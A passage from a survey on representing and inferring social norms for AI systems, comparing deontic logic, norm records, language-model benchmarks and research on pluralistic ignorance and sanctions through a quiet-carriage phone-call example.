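6. O*s* → O*c*, from 5 by inheritance.
7. O*c*, from 4 and 6: the passenger ought to call.
8. ¬O¬*c*, from 7, because obligations do not conflict. This contradicts 1.

James Forrester published a version in 1984 about a murderer who ought to murder gently, and Roderick Chisholm had described a related puzzle in 1963. The contradiction is a serious problem for a software agent because any statement follows from a contradiction in classical logic.

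Rewriting the second rule as O(*c* → *s*), so that the obligation covers the whole conditional, removes the contradiction but leaves the rule without content. In standard deontic logic, O¬*c* already implies O(*c* → anything), so it would be equally true that a passenger who calls ought to shout.

One better repair that logicians have proposed is a special conditional obligation, O(*s* | *c*), based on a ranking of situations. Silence is best, a soft call is worse and a loud call is worst. The best situations overall contain no call, and the best of those with a call contain a soft one, so both rules are true. But the second rule is hard to apply, because one can no longer conclude from the fact that the passenger is calling that the passenger ought to speak softly. Many logicians allow that step only when the condition is settled and nobody can change it. A caller can hang up at any moment,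 so on a strict reading they would never allow the step in the carriage. The linguist Angelika Kratzer reached similar results by treating "if" as a phrase that narrows the situations to which "ought" applies.

José Carmo and Andrew Jones distinguish ideal obligations from actual ones. Ideally, the passenger ought not to call. Once the passenger has firmly decided to call, there is an actual obligation to speak softly, because the passenger can still choose how loudly to speak. There is no actual obligation to call, because that choice is already settled. The distinction has the clear advantage of keeping the breach on record. However, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* objects that "ought" does not seem to have two meanings, and that it is unclear which kind of obligation should guide action. *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (2026), which uses formal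 logics to check language models' reasoning, includes Carmo and Jones's system for situations in which someone has already violated an obligation.

Another option is to give up inheritance, which blocks step 6. Ross's paradox is an independent reason to do so, since inheritance implies that someone who ought to post a letter also ought to post it or burn it. But without inheritance, a duty to switch off one's phone and laptop no longer implies a duty to switch off one's phone. The passenger would also still have a duty not to call and a duty to call softly, and could not fulfil both.

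*A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) instead requires every derived obligation to be consistent with the facts. Once the passenger is calling, the duty not to call would no longer apply, leaving only the duty to speak softly. An agent built this way would need another way to record that the caller had done something wrong. Attaching times to obligations helps with some similar puzzles, such as a duty to apologise on Saturday for a promise broken on Friday, but not with this one, because the caller breaks the first rule and follows the second at the same moment.

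The ranking looks like the most useful of these repairs for social norms, because passengers do treat some breaches as worse than others and react accordingly. But none of the repairs is generally accepted, and a developer's choice of logic determines which everyday inferences are lost.

Logic is the most precise form, and a specialist can inspect every step of a derivation. Its coverage is poor because someone has to translate each norm by hand. Even then, the formula O¬*c* does not settle whether a whispered voice message counts as a call. Savarimuthu and colleagues call such symbolic reasoning brittle and consider it unrealistic to expect agents to know every norm in advance where norms change.

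### Language models and deontic inference

Coverage would matter less if language models could translate norms into logic or draw the inferences themselves. Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025), in *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave five models short deontic inferences to judge. GPT-4o got 84 per cent right, or 97 per cent when the prompt included worked examples. It got 94 per cent right when the sentences agreed with common sense but 72 per cent when they contradicted it, although the logic was the same.

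Most of the models had trouble inferring that what is obligatory is permitted. GPT-4o denied that "You can choose to take care of your health" follows from "You must take care of your health". That is a defensible reading of "can choose to", so the item tests wording as much as logic. The models also tended to accept Ross's paradox, agreeing that if someone must tell the truth, then they must tell the truth or lie. This inference uses inheritance, the same step that produces the soft-call contradiction. Ozeki and colleagues did not test rules about breaches, so we don't know whether the models would follow the whole derivation.

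Recognising a breach is a separate skill. *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tests models on a classic psychological task, which is to pick the cards that could reveal a violation of a rule. In one item, a guard must unlock the door if it is sunny. The correct cards are "sunny" and "guard leaving", but only three of nine models chose exactly those. Several picked the card on which the guard unlocks the door, which cannot reveal a breach whatever the weather. This item illustrates the errors but does not measure how often they occur.

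*DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) tests longer reasoning on 6,232 tasks about taxes, airline baggage, housing law and immigration appeals. The models received the relevant rules and either answered directly or translated the rules and facts into Prolog, a programming language for logical rules, for a separate program to run. The table gives the best score among eight general-purpose models on the hardest tasks in each area.

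| Task | Answering directly | Through Prolog |
|---|---|---|
| Computing tax owed (accuracy, %) | 41.2 | 44.4 |
| Computing baggage fees (accuracy, %) | 37.8 | 90.8 |
| Judging claims about tax (macro F1, %) | 70.0 | 52.7 |
| Judging immigration appeals (macro F1, %) | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Answering housing-law questions (macro F1, %) | 32.1 | 46.8 |

The difference is clearly larger than the uncertainty only for baggage fees, and there it depended on worked examples. Without them, the same model's score through Prolog fell from 90.8 to 18.5 per cent. Many of the programs ran without errors but gave wrong answers. The researchers picked these tasks for their difficulty, and the models date from 2025, so newer ones may well do better. Prolog's lasting advantage is that a person can read the program and find the rule that was misread. But social norms, unlike baggage policies, don't come with an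 official text, so the model would first have to decide what the rule is.

### A record of who expects what

Because a social norm rests on what people expect of one another, developers could also record the expectations themselves. An entry for one carriage might look like this, with invented figures:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rule and situation | No phone calls in the quiet carriage of the morning train |
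| Whose expectations | Regular passengers |
| Believe that most others stay off the phone | 90 per cent |
| Believe that most others disapprove of calls | 85 per cent |
| Disapprove of calls themselves | 40 per cent |
| Reaction they expect | A frown, then a request to step outside |

This entry describes a norm that most passengers follow for one another's sake without caring about it themselves. A reader could predict from it that the silence might end if passengers discussed it openly. No rule of thumb, frame or formula above would reveal this.

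None of the collections described so far contains such a record. Social Chemistry 101 comes closest, since its workers estimated how many people would agree with a rule and how much pressure they or people they knew felt. But the workers did not say which people they had in mind, and no label records what others do. NormBank's label "expected" covers both what duty requires and what is very likely, so a system that learned from this label alone could not tell a norm, such as staying off the phone, from a habit, such as looking out of the window.

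A record of expectations is precise about one group at one time, and an outsider can check it by asking the group again. It covers less than any other form, because every group and situation needs its own survey. A developer who doubts a figure also needs another survey to correct it.

### Leaving the norm in the weights

The easiest option is to write nothing down and ask the model. This covers as many norms as the model's training text does, and GPT-4.5's accurate estimates of American ratings suggest that the weights contain a lot of information about everyday norms.

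But the carriage rule isn't written anywhere in the model's weights, so an inspector can examine only the model's answers, which can vary with the question. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) translates models' moral answers into deontic formulas to expose such inconsistencies. In one scenario, the answer to one prompt treated respect for the truth as an absolute duty, the answer to another made it conditional, and the answer to a third treated morality as a matter of individual values. The first two answers contradict each other only if they refer to the same duty, so the translation also needs checking. Single words can also affect a model's answers. *Deontological Keyword Bias* (2025) reports that models were more likely to judge that a sentence expresses an obligation when it contained terms such as "must". A model might therefore mistake "You must try the soup" on a menu for an obligation.

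The other weakness is that the norms are hard to correct. Developers can fine-tune the model on new examples, but as Savarimuthu and colleagues point out, this leaves it with a fixed set of norms until the next round of training. They propose using the language model as the reasoning engine of a multi-agent system and storing newly discovered norms in a separate memory. An agent would describe its situation and ask the model which norms apply, or supply a norm and ask whether it applies. It would then choose an action that conforms to the relevant norms. If somebody told it off, it could infer a norm from the reaction and store that too.

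Their example is Rosie, a childcare robot. A child under three asks for a large pair of scissors to cut paper. Rosie asks the language model whether fetching them would break any norms, learns that it would break two, and asks for an alternative. The model suggests safety scissors, with the mother's consent. Rosie follows the suggestion and stores the new, more specific norms for later use.

Savarimuthu and colleagues propose this but report no experiment with it. It combines the coverage of the model's weights with a memory that a person can read, edit or delete from. How well it works would depend on what Rosie writes down. If the entry says only "no large scissors", without the child's age or the danger of injury, Rosie might still refuse them when the child is twelve.

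## Finding the norms that apply to a situation, and handling exceptions and conflicts

Before a model can apply a norm, it has to work out which norms bear on the case, a task called norm inference. It can infer them from how people behave and react to one another or from a description of a situation, and the two require different methods. Inference from a description has five steps: noticing the relevant facts, retrieving or generating candidate norms, checking whether their conditions hold, looking for defeaters, and settling any conflict between the norms that remain.

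### An emergency call in the quiet carriage

Suppose a model must judge from a short description whether Tom may answer his phone. Tom is on a morning train, in a carriage with a "quiet" sign, and the woman opposite him is asleep. His phone vibrates, and the screen shows the number of the hospital where his mother had an operation yesterday.

1. *Notice the facts.* The sign, the sleeping woman, the hospital and the operation all matter. The time of day probably doesn't.
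2. *Find candidate norms.* Passengers don't take calls in a quiet carriage. People avoid waking strangers. They answer urgent calls about close family. They don't discuss a relative's health where others can hear.
3. *Check the conditions.* The sign covers this carriage and Tom is a passenger, so the norm against calls applies. The norm about privacy applies only if he would have to discuss the operation within earshot.
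4. *Look for defeaters.* The call may be an emergency, which would usually excuse answering. But a further fact can defeat a defeater. If the hospital is only ringing with a survey about its car park, the excuse disappears.
5. *Settle the conflict.* Tom has good reason to answer and good reason to keep quiet. He can answer, ask the caller to wait, and walk to the space between the carriages.

The fourth and fifth steps overlap, because the emergency can be treated as an exception or as a conflict. If the norm against calls has an exception for emergencies, it no longer restricts Tom, and he could talk at his seat for as long as the emergency lasts. If the norm still applies but his duty to his mother outweighs it, he should disturb the others as little as he can. Most passengers would probably expect him to step outside or keep it short, so the norm seems to keep some force even when he is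 right to answer. A system that records only that calls are okay in an emergency would miss that he should still limit the disturbance.

### Asking for a missing fact

Suppose a user writes only that a man took a call in the quiet carriage, and asks whether that was rude. The verdict may depend on who was calling, which the user hasn't mentioned. The model could guess, give a conditional answer ("yes, unless it was urgent") or ask. Users are unlikely to want to answer many questions, so a model that asks needs a way to choose which question to ask.

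*ClarifyDelphi* (Pyatkin, Hwang and colleagues, 2022) describes a model trained to ask the question whose possible answers would change the verdict most. The researchers first collected about 33,000 questions that crowd workers would ask before giving advice on everyday situations, and trained a model to write similar ones. For each question it wrote, another model invented a strengthener, which is an answer that supports the usual verdict, and a weakener, which is an answer that undermines it. The researchers added each answer to the situation and had Delphi, the earlier model that gives moral verdicts, estimate the probability that people would find the action bad, OK or good.

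The table applies this to the carriage, with invented probabilities.

| Question | Answer | Bad | OK | Good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who was calling? | A friend, for a chat | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Who was calling? | A hospital | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| What colour was the phone? | Black | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| What colour was the phone? | Red | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |

The reward for a question is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between its two rows, which measures how much two distributions differ. If *P* and *Q* are the rows and *M* is their average, the divergence is *H*(*M*) − ½[*H*(*P*) + *H*(*Q*)], where *H* is entropy, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*. Entropy is higher when probability is more spread out. Asking who was calling has a reward of about 0.54, and asking about the colour has a reward of 0. Training then adjusted the model's weights to make high-reward questions more likely.

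Pyatkin and colleagues asked human raters whether they could think of one answer to each question that would support their verdict and another that would flip it. ClarifyDelphi scored 0.44 on this measure, compared with 0.37 for a system that always asked "why". A third system wrote many questions and picked the one with the highest divergence. Answers to its questions flipped Delphi's verdict more often than answers to ClarifyDelphi's did (33 per cent against 25), but it scored only 0.35 with the raters. A question that changes Delphi's verdict may therefore not change a person's, so the method depends heavily on how well the verdict model matches human judgment. Today's models predict verdicts much better than Delphi did, so the same method might now choose better questions.

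### Noticing what matters in a scene

With video, the model has to pick out the relevant facts itself. *EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses clips of daily life filmed from the wearer's viewpoint and offers a choice of actions with justifications. For *NORA* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), people reviewed *EgoNormia*'s answers and often disagreed with them. In a clip of someone mowing a lawn, for example, the preferred answer was to rake up the clippings, which should be done after mowing.

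In the NoRA benchmark, a model sees frames from about five seconds of video and has to propose what the person wearing the camera could reasonably do next, without a list of options to choose from. People annotated 190 of the 1,420 clips, and GPT-5.4 annotated the rest. The human annotators listed the visible facts, the reasons those facts gave for acting, and at least three reasonable actions. They sorted the reasons into those the wearer must, should or may consider, and noted missing facts that could change the decision.

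The overall score is the cube root of *A* × *F* × *S*, averaged over clips. *A* measures how well the model's proposed actions match the annotators', *F* does the same for facts, and *S* measures whether the model attached the right facts and reasons to each action. Multiplying the three means a sensible action can't make up for missing facts. GPT-5.2 had the highest overall score of the 12 models on the human-annotated clips, 0.385 (*A* = 0.368, *F* = 0.423, *S* = 0.379).

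In one clip, the camera wearer has picked up a shuttlecock and is holding it out to a nearby badminton player. Qwen3-VL-8B recognised the game but not the handover, and its output was to serve the shuttlecock over the net to keep a rally going.

These scores measure agreement with the annotators, so a low score need not mean poor judgment. When three people each chose an action for 30 of the clips, their choices scored 0.257 for similarity to the annotators' actions. The 12 models scored between 0.281 and 0.386 when asked for a single action, but the comparison is loose because they judged more clips and saw still frames. Li and colleagues report that proposing actions was often the models' weakest skill. But when they checked 216 low- and medium-scoring actions by hand, they found some that were reasonable but missing from the list, and others that the scoring program had failed to match.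 After correction, *A* rose from 0.319 to 0.360 on the clips they checked, which put it above the score for supporting an action with the right facts and reasons, so NoRA doesn't settle which step is hardest.

### Generating the norms

Once a model has the facts, it needs candidate norms. In *NORMCRAFT*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model, the norm generator, to read a situation and write up to three norms that apply. An unmodified model, the responder, then reads both and writes the reply. In their example, someone asks for advice about sunscreen, and the norms prompt the responder to also mention clothing suitable for the place.

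To train the generator, Zhang and colleagues took 610 norms from 124 countries and regions and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write scenes around them. For 340 of the norms, the training set has three scenes: one before anyone has acted, one in which someone follows the norm, and one in which someone breaks it. In a version set in a carriage, Tom's phone is ringing in the first scene, he has let it ring out in the second, and he is chatting on it in the third. The generator has to produce the same norm for all three scenes. This should discourage it from treating whatever people do as the local rule, for example by concluding from Tom's chatting that calls are fine. The other 270 norms have only a scene in which someone breaks them. For most breaches, the generator also has to identify which part of the behaviour conflicts with the norm.

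SafeWorld, the main test, has 483 questions about cultural norms, each with a reference norm. Coverage is the percentage of replies that state the reference norm at least once. Faithfulness is the percentage of a reply's claims about norms that match the reference norm, averaged over all replies. The responder was Qwen3.5-4B, and every norm generator in the table was a version of the larger Qwen3.5-9B.

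| Source of norms | Coverage | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4 | 31.7 |
| None, but responder fine-tuned on good replies | 58.8 | 39.1 |
| Untrained generator | 72.7 | 43.4 |
| Untrained generator with a reasoning step | 67.3 | 41.8 |
| Untrained generator with retrieved norms (better of two methods) | 68.3 | 42.5 |
| Untrained generator with three examples | 74.1 | 49.3 |
| NormCraft | 76.8 | 53.2 |

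NormCraft beat fine-tuning the responder by 18.0 points on coverage and 14.1 on faithfulness. Most of the coverage gain came from writing the norms down first, since even the untrained generator beat the fine-tuned responder by 13.9 points. Some of that lead may come from using a second, larger model. Training the generator helped faithfulness more than coverage, raising faithfulness by 9.8 points.

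Giving the untrained generator the three closest matches from the training norms lowered both SafeWorld scores but raised both scores on CultureBank, a second set of open-ended questions. A stored norm can resemble the situation without applying to it, so the model still has to check the conditions of the norms it retrieves.

Longer reasoning doesn't guarantee better norms. Asking the untrained generator to reason before writing its norms worsened results on all four open-ended measures, two on SafeWorld and two on CultureBank. Some of the SafeWorld loss may have come from formatting errors, because the system discarded badly formatted norms and let the responder answer without any.

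A language model scored all these replies. Two people then scored replies to 50 of the SafeWorld questions without knowing which system had written them. They scored the untrained generator with three examples in its prompt slightly higher than NormCraft, with 75.0 against 73.0 for coverage and 47.6 against 45.8 for faithfulness. The sample is too small to show which is better, so a few examples may work as well as the training. NormCraft still beat the fine-tuned responder on coverage, but its lead on faithfulness was uncertain.

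SafeWorld also makes part of the task easy. For 291 of the questions, the generator's instructions were to identify which norm the described conduct violates, so it didn't have to detect a violation first. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their system has no explicit mechanism for handling conflicting norms. If the generator produced both "stay off the phone" and "answer urgent calls about family", the responder would have to choose between them without guidance.

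### Using norms to understand a request

People also rely on norms to work out what a speaker means. If someone serving coffee asks for a mug, they want a clean one, but someone washing up probably wants a dirty one. Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues (2026), in *Where Norms and References Collide*, built a test of this called SNIC. They wrote 120 scenes with an ambiguous request and asked 210 people which object the speaker meant. They kept the 51 scenes in which the object favoured by the intended norm got the most votes or tied for the most. A program then varied the objects and settings to make 9,000 questions, 1,000 for each of seven norms and each of two conflicts between norms. In one conflict, a hazard such as broken glass takes priority over dirty items.

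Abrams and colleagues tested 12 models from 2024 and 2025. GPT-4.1 chose the expected object in 57.0 per cent of cases from the description alone, and in 59.6 per cent when it also received a precise logical description of the scene. When the researchers added a list of the norms, it scored 99.6 per cent. GPT-4o-mini rose from 51.4 to 93.6 per cent with the list, but Llama-3 3B scored only 26.6 per cent.

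The researchers conclude that models can follow such norms but don't know them well, which is probably part of the explanation. But a model can also learn from the list which of several reasonable readings the researchers had in mind. Depending on the norm, only 31 to 65 per cent of people's answers named the expected object and nothing else, so people without the list would also have fallen well short of 99.6 per cent. Agreement was especially low for the two conflicts, at 37 and 31 per cent. The norms for these cases already state what takes priority, so a model that receives them doesn't have to resolve the conflict itself. SNIC also rules out clarifying questions by design, whereas a robot in a real kitchen could ask which mug someone meant.

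### Exceptions that nobody has listed

No developer can list everything that might justify breaking a rule. *When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2022) tested models on exceptions that weren't listed in advance. Its dataset, MoralExceptQA, has 148 short stories about rules against jumping a queue, interfering with other people's property, and cannonballing into the pool at a summer camp. The stories differ in whether the act would defeat the rule's purpose, who would benefit and who would be harmed.

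The pool rule resembles the one in the quiet carriage. In some stories, the camp bans cannonballs because the noise distracts children in a nearby art tent, and 70 per cent of participants would still let a child jump in to escape a bee. In others, the ban protects the children's art from splashes, and only 32 per cent would allow a cannonball by a small girl who never makes much noise but makes a big splash. In the queue stories, 88 per cent would let a diabetic customer who urgently needs sugar go first, but only 5 per cent would do the same for a traveller whose flight leaves in three hours.

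Jin and colleagues also wrote a prompt, MoralCoT, that makes a model consider, before giving a verdict, the rule's purpose and what people would gain or lose if someone broke it. It raised InstructGPT's F1 score from 53.9 to 64.5, compared with 49.4 for random guessing. When asked separately whether an act fitted the rule's purpose, InstructGPT scored 36.6, below the 41.5 for random guessing. InstructGPT is far weaker than current models.

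A reasoning step improved the verdicts in MoralExceptQA but made NormCraft's untrained generator worse. Sun, Gao and colleagues (2025) found both effects with a single prompt, MoralCoT, in *Explainable Ethical Assessment on Human Behaviors by Generating Conflicting Social Norms*. It raised ChatGPT's accuracy from 72.5 to 77.1 per cent on Moral Stories, the collection of short stories that each involve one norm, but lowered it from 70.0 to 60.3 per cent on ETHICS, a set of judgments about justice, duty and virtue. Perhaps the prompt's questions help when there is a definite rule with a purpose to consider, and otherwise distract the model.

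### Norms for and against the same action

Sun and colleagues also built ClarityEthic, which generates a reason and a norm in favour of an action, and a reason and a norm against it. For a witness who stays silent about a crime, it generated the norm "It is bad to be a snitch" for staying silent and "It is good to speak up against crimes" against it. The opposing side scored higher (0.995 versus 0.955), so ClarityEthic classified the silence as wrong.

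ClarityEthic's verdicts on Moral Stories were 83.8 per cent accurate, compared with 80.6 per cent for the same kind of model with ordinary fine-tuning. Training on norms and reasons seems to have improved the model, but it normally computes the verdict from the action alone, without using the norms it generates. When the researchers added those norms to the input, accuracy fell slightly, to 82.7 per cent. The norms show users both sides of the conflict, but they don't explain why the model favoured one.

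### Ranking the norms that conflict

Norms don't need to be ranked when one action satisfies them all well enough. Tom can answer the hospital without waking the sleeping woman if he leaves his seat. A system that only judges the options it is given would miss this action if nobody had listed it. When no such action exists, a system has to decide which norm takes priority.

A model could resolve conflicts by specificity, as lawyers do when two laws conflict, so that the norm with the narrower conditions takes priority. A norm that lets conductors phone ahead about missed connections would override the general norm against calls. This is easy to program if the norms have explicit conditions, as they do in NormBank, because a program can check whether one norm's conditions include all of the other's. Specificity doesn't help Tom, because neither of the norms in his case is narrower than the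 other. The norm against calls covers any caller in a quiet carriage, and the norm about family emergencies covers any place.

Another is purpose. A norm gives way when breaking it wouldn't defeat its purpose, as with a phone call in an otherwise empty quiet carriage. Participants in MoralExceptQA reasoned somewhat like this when they refused to make an exception for the quiet child who would splash the art. But if a passenger is sleeping opposite, the call does defeat the rule's purpose, and someone still has to decide whether sleep matters more than news of an operation.

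That suggests comparing how bad each breach would be. SNIC does this by giving priority to hazards, and NoRA does it by sorting reasons according to whether the wearer must, should or may consider them. But harm is hard to estimate. Jin and colleagues used a study that asked 100 people how much someone would have to pay them to accept damage to their property. InstructGPT's estimates of these amounts were much further off than its estimates for a set of general actions, especially when the property had sentimental value. Adding up harms can also give strange results. If enough passengers found the call mildly annoying, their combined annoyance would outweigh Tom's need to hear about his mother.

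MoralCoT is based on contractualism, which judges actions by what the people affected would agree to. In one of the property stories, a stranger offers Hank money to paint his neighbour's mailbox blue without asking. Jin and colleagues report that many people find this acceptable for a million dollars, especially if Hank gives the neighbour a good share, presumably because the neighbour would have agreed. In the carriage, any passenger might one day get a call like Tom's, so most would probably accept a rule that allows short emergency calls. They would have no such reason to accept long chats. They would also want Tom to step outside if he can, because that is little trouble for him and lets them sleep.

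This seems the best of the four for social norms. It takes purpose and harm into account, since people would consider both before agreeing, and it explains why an overridden norm still affects how Tom should behave. But the model usually can't ask the people affected, so it has to predict their answers, and it may substitute the view of whichever group is most common in its training data. All participants in Jin and colleagues' studies lived in the United States. People can also go along with a norm that harms them because they have little power to refuse, as with honour killing, and a model that mistook their compliance for agreement would endorse the norm.

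## Working out what people expect of one another and who may react to a breach

People sometimes comply with norms they would rather drop, so it is hard to infer their opinions from their behaviour, or the reverse. Whether a passenger answers the phone in a train carriage depends partly on what they believe the other passengers want and on who might object. To predict what will happen, a model therefore needs to represent beliefs about other people's beliefs.

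### A rule that most people privately dislike

Suppose 100 people regularly travel in the same quiet carriage. Thirty privately approve of the ban on phone calls, and the other 70 would allow short ones, but most passengers believe that 70 approve of the ban. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, which means that members of a group misjudge what the others think and err in the same direction.

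Suppose also that a passenger who wants to make a short call gains 5 points from making it, but loses 1 point through disapproval for every ten passengers who approve of the ban. A passenger who believes that 70 approve expects to lose 7 points, and so doesn't call. Since only 30 actually approve, the caller would lose just 3 points and come out 2 points ahead.

Since nobody calls, nobody discovers the mistake. Passengers take the silence as support for the ban, although its opponents are just as quiet as its supporters. A review by the psychologist Dale Miller, *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023), describes the same error in lecture halls, where confused students ask no questions and each concludes from the others' silence that everyone else has understood.

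Now suppose the conductor announces the true figure over the loudspeaker. The table shows what two models would predict.

| What the model knows | Before the announcement | After the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Private opinions only | Up to 70 passengers will make calls | No change |
| Private opinions and beliefs about others' opinions | Hardly anyone will make calls | Up to 70 passengers may start to |

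A model that uses only people's private opinions wrongly predicts phone calls in a silent carriage. It also wrongly predicts that the announcement will have no effect, because nobody's opinion of the ban has changed.

Seventy is an upper limit. Some passengers may not believe the figure or may doubt that the others heard it. Anyone who learned it from a private letter could still expect frowns from people who hadn't. Thirty passengers do want quiet, so a caller sitting beside one may still meet disapproval. Some of the 70 may also find they dislike the noise once calls begin.

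Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, measured the effect of such a correction in Saudi Arabia, where husbands commonly make the final decision about whether their wives take jobs. They surveyed 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, in groups of 30 from the same area. In anonymous answers, 87 per cent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but about three-quarters of the men underestimated how many in their group had agreed.

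The researchers told a random half of the men the true number. Each man then chose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching app. Of the men who had heard the number, 32 per cent chose the app, compared with 23 per cent of the others. Three to five months later, about 16 per cent of the men who had heard the number said their wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6 per cent of the others.

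The correction changed behaviour, but far fewer than 87 per cent of the men signed up. A man may approve of women's right to work without wanting his own wife to look for a job, and signing up meant giving up the gift card. Corrections may also work better in some places than in others. In *Conformity to social norm interventions is not amplified in tighter nations*, telling people how many others shared their climate views raised support for climate policies where norms are loose but had no detectable effect where they are strict, though the difference was not statistically significant after adjusting for multiple tests.

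If nobody corrects people's mistaken beliefs about a norm, their private opinions can drift towards the norm they imagine. *Coevolutionary Dynamics of Actions and Opinions in Social Networks* (2022) recounts a study of drinking at Princeton by Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller, in which male students' own attitudes had moved towards the heavy-drinking culture by December. A model that predicts opinion in the carriage a year from now should therefore allow for the number of supporters rising above 30.

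### Whether models can estimate these beliefs

When asked directly, some models can estimate what people think others believe. Powdthavee and Geiger (2026), in *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, used a survey in which people in 125 countries said whether they would give 1 per cent of their household income to fight global warming and estimated how many others in their country would. On average, respondents underestimated others' willingness by 28.7 percentage points.

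The researchers gave four models each country's name and the share of people there who were actually willing, then asked how many others people there believed were willing. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 4 Maverick missed the average belief by about 5 points, GPT-4o mini by 14 and Gemini 2.5 Flash by 15. When given only the country's name, Claude and Llama missed by about 8 points.

The two better models clearly distinguished what people think from what they believe others think. But people in most of these countries underestimate the true figure, so a model could predict their estimates fairly well by subtracting a fixed amount from it. That shortcut would fail in the carriage, where people overestimate support for the ban. Claude was also only about as accurate as an ordinary regression on the same kind of data.

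Simulated groups respond less reliably to a correction. YS (2026), in *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, built groups of 20 agents, all running the same model, and instructed 16 of them (80 per cent) to oppose a policy privately and the other 4 to support it. After a discussion in which most of the opponents hid their views, GPT-4o agents estimated on average that 49 per cent of the group privately opposed the policy, and GPT-4o-mini agents estimated 66 per cent.

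These estimates aren't clearly mistakes, since the agents had heard little open opposition. Their weak response to the truth is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to use such groups to predict how people will react to an announcement. When one agent reported an anonymous poll showing 80 per cent opposition, open opposition rose by more than 30 points in only 36 per cent of discussions among Llama 3.3 agents, 25 per cent for GPT-4o, 8 per cent for GPT-4o-mini and none for Kimi-K2.7. With GPT-4o and Llama, saying that several people had privately shared the speaker's concerns worked better than reporting the poll. These percentages are rough, however, because the opponents were told to fit in and a program scored the discussions by counting keywords.

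Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Consensus*, asked four copies of a model to make the same decision, such as whether a bank should approve an unusual transfer. After the copies decided separately, the researchers showed them vague comments that hinted at a wrong answer. In 56 to 77 per cent of cases across nine models, the copies misjudged what most of the others had privately decided. The accuracy of Gemini 3.5 Flash's own decisions fell from 78 to 61 per cent, then returned to 78 per cent when the copies saw one another's original decisions.

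That recovery doesn't prove that false beliefs about the group caused the errors, because the original decisions also gave each copy three more opinions on the right answer. The researchers also supplied the comments, so the copies were partly drawing reasonable conclusions from misleading evidence.

### Who has standing to object

A passenger who expects disapproval also has to work out who might express it. The conductor can tell a caller to stop, and a friend can nudge the caller's arm. A stranger who crosses the carriage to lecture the caller may cause more offence than the call. People have standing to sanction a breach when others accept that it is their place to react.

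A person doesn't have to be the injured party to have standing to object to a breach. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) gives the example of someone in a bar who rebukes an acquaintance for an ethnic slur, whether or not the speaker belongs to the group it insults. It adds that culture determines which roles may sanction which others, and for what. In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, sanctions also teach bystanders what is acceptable, so frowning at a passenger who is on the phone may deter the next passenger from making a call. Convention partly determines what counts as a sanction, so a pointed cough works only if people recognise it as a complaint.

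Models seem to respond less well to indirect sanctions. In *SCENE*, Jacniacki and Bilski (2026) placed six models in simulated group chats that had an unstated norm, and the other members reacted if the model broke it. The models apologised or changed course after 80 per cent of direct complaints but only 61 per cent of mocking ones. They may have missed the criticism, or taken the mockery as an invitation to joke back.

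People can misjudge the effects of sanctions too. In *Perception and misperception of social corrections*, Abumalloh, Halabi and colleagues (2026) asked 325 social media users in the United Kingdom about publicly challenging an acquaintance whose post went against gender equality or social inclusion. The users expected a challenge to damage the relationship more, and change the acquaintance's behaviour less, than they said would happen if they were challenged themselves. If their answers about themselves are accurate, pluralistic ignorance also discourages people from objecting, but they may overestimate how well they take criticism.

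### NormReact

Rai, Bicchieri and colleagues built a dataset called NormReact to test whether models can predict reactions to a breach. They took 450 everyday violations from Social Chemistry 101, such as wearing a friend's underwear, and wrote versions with a male violator and versions with a female one. 871 people in the United States each judged three scenarios, reporting how the violator and various observers would feel, and what the observers would and should do. The possible actions were doing nothing, gossiping, confronting the violator verbally or physically, informing an authority, staying away, praising and celebrating.

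The observers were close ties (family and close friends), weak ties (such as coworkers and acquaintances) or strangers. The table shows how often people chose inaction or confrontation.

| Observer | Do nothing (%) | Confront the violator (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Close tie | 22 | 35 |
| Weak tie | 38 | 12.5 |
| Stranger | 60 | 8 |

People expect strangers to intervene least, even though they expect them to disapprove at least as much. Anger, contempt and disgust made up 65 per cent of the emotions people attributed to strangers and 47 per cent of those they attributed to close ties. A model that predicted reactions from disapproval alone would therefore wrongly expect strangers to intervene most. People probably expect strangers to hold back because they lack the standing to intervene, though fear of the violator's response could produce the same pattern.

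The researchers gave the same questions to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and three smaller open-weight models (GPT-OSS-20B, Llama 4 Scout and Gemma 3 12B). The models predicted more gossip and verbal confrontation than people did. For weak ties, the open-weight models' predictions of gossip exceeded people's by up to 66 percentage points. The models also predicted fewer gentle reactions. Shame and guilt made up 19 per cent of the emotions people expected close ties to feel, but only 4 to 11 per cent of those the models predicted. In the carriage, a caller's embarrassed sister might apologise to nearby passengers, which a model that predicts only condemnation would miss.

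People gave different answers about what observers would do and what they should do, especially for gossip, which they expected but did not endorse. The models' answers also differed. When asked what observers should do, the models moved from gossip to verbal confrontation, a more direct punishment, while people still preferred restraint.

Rai and colleagues also scored how well the models predicted whether an observer would sanction the violator at all. The paper gives two contradictory sets of average F1 scores. For close ties, for example, one average is 0.8 and the other is 0.69. Both sets show lower scores for weak ties than for close ties, and the only average given for strangers is lower still.

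Part of this decline may occur because the F1 score for detecting sanctions tends to fall as sanctions become rarer. A program that always predicted a sanction would score 0.88 if 78 per cent of cases led to one, but only 0.57 if 40 per cent did, even though its predictions would be the same for strangers and close friends.

### Missing concepts or poor calibration

Rai and colleagues conclude that current models are insensitive to the reference network, do not distinguish between empirical and normative expectations about enforcement, and lack the idea that a decision to sanction depends on what people believe others do and expect. Their data support these conclusions much less well than they support the finding that the models are too punitive.

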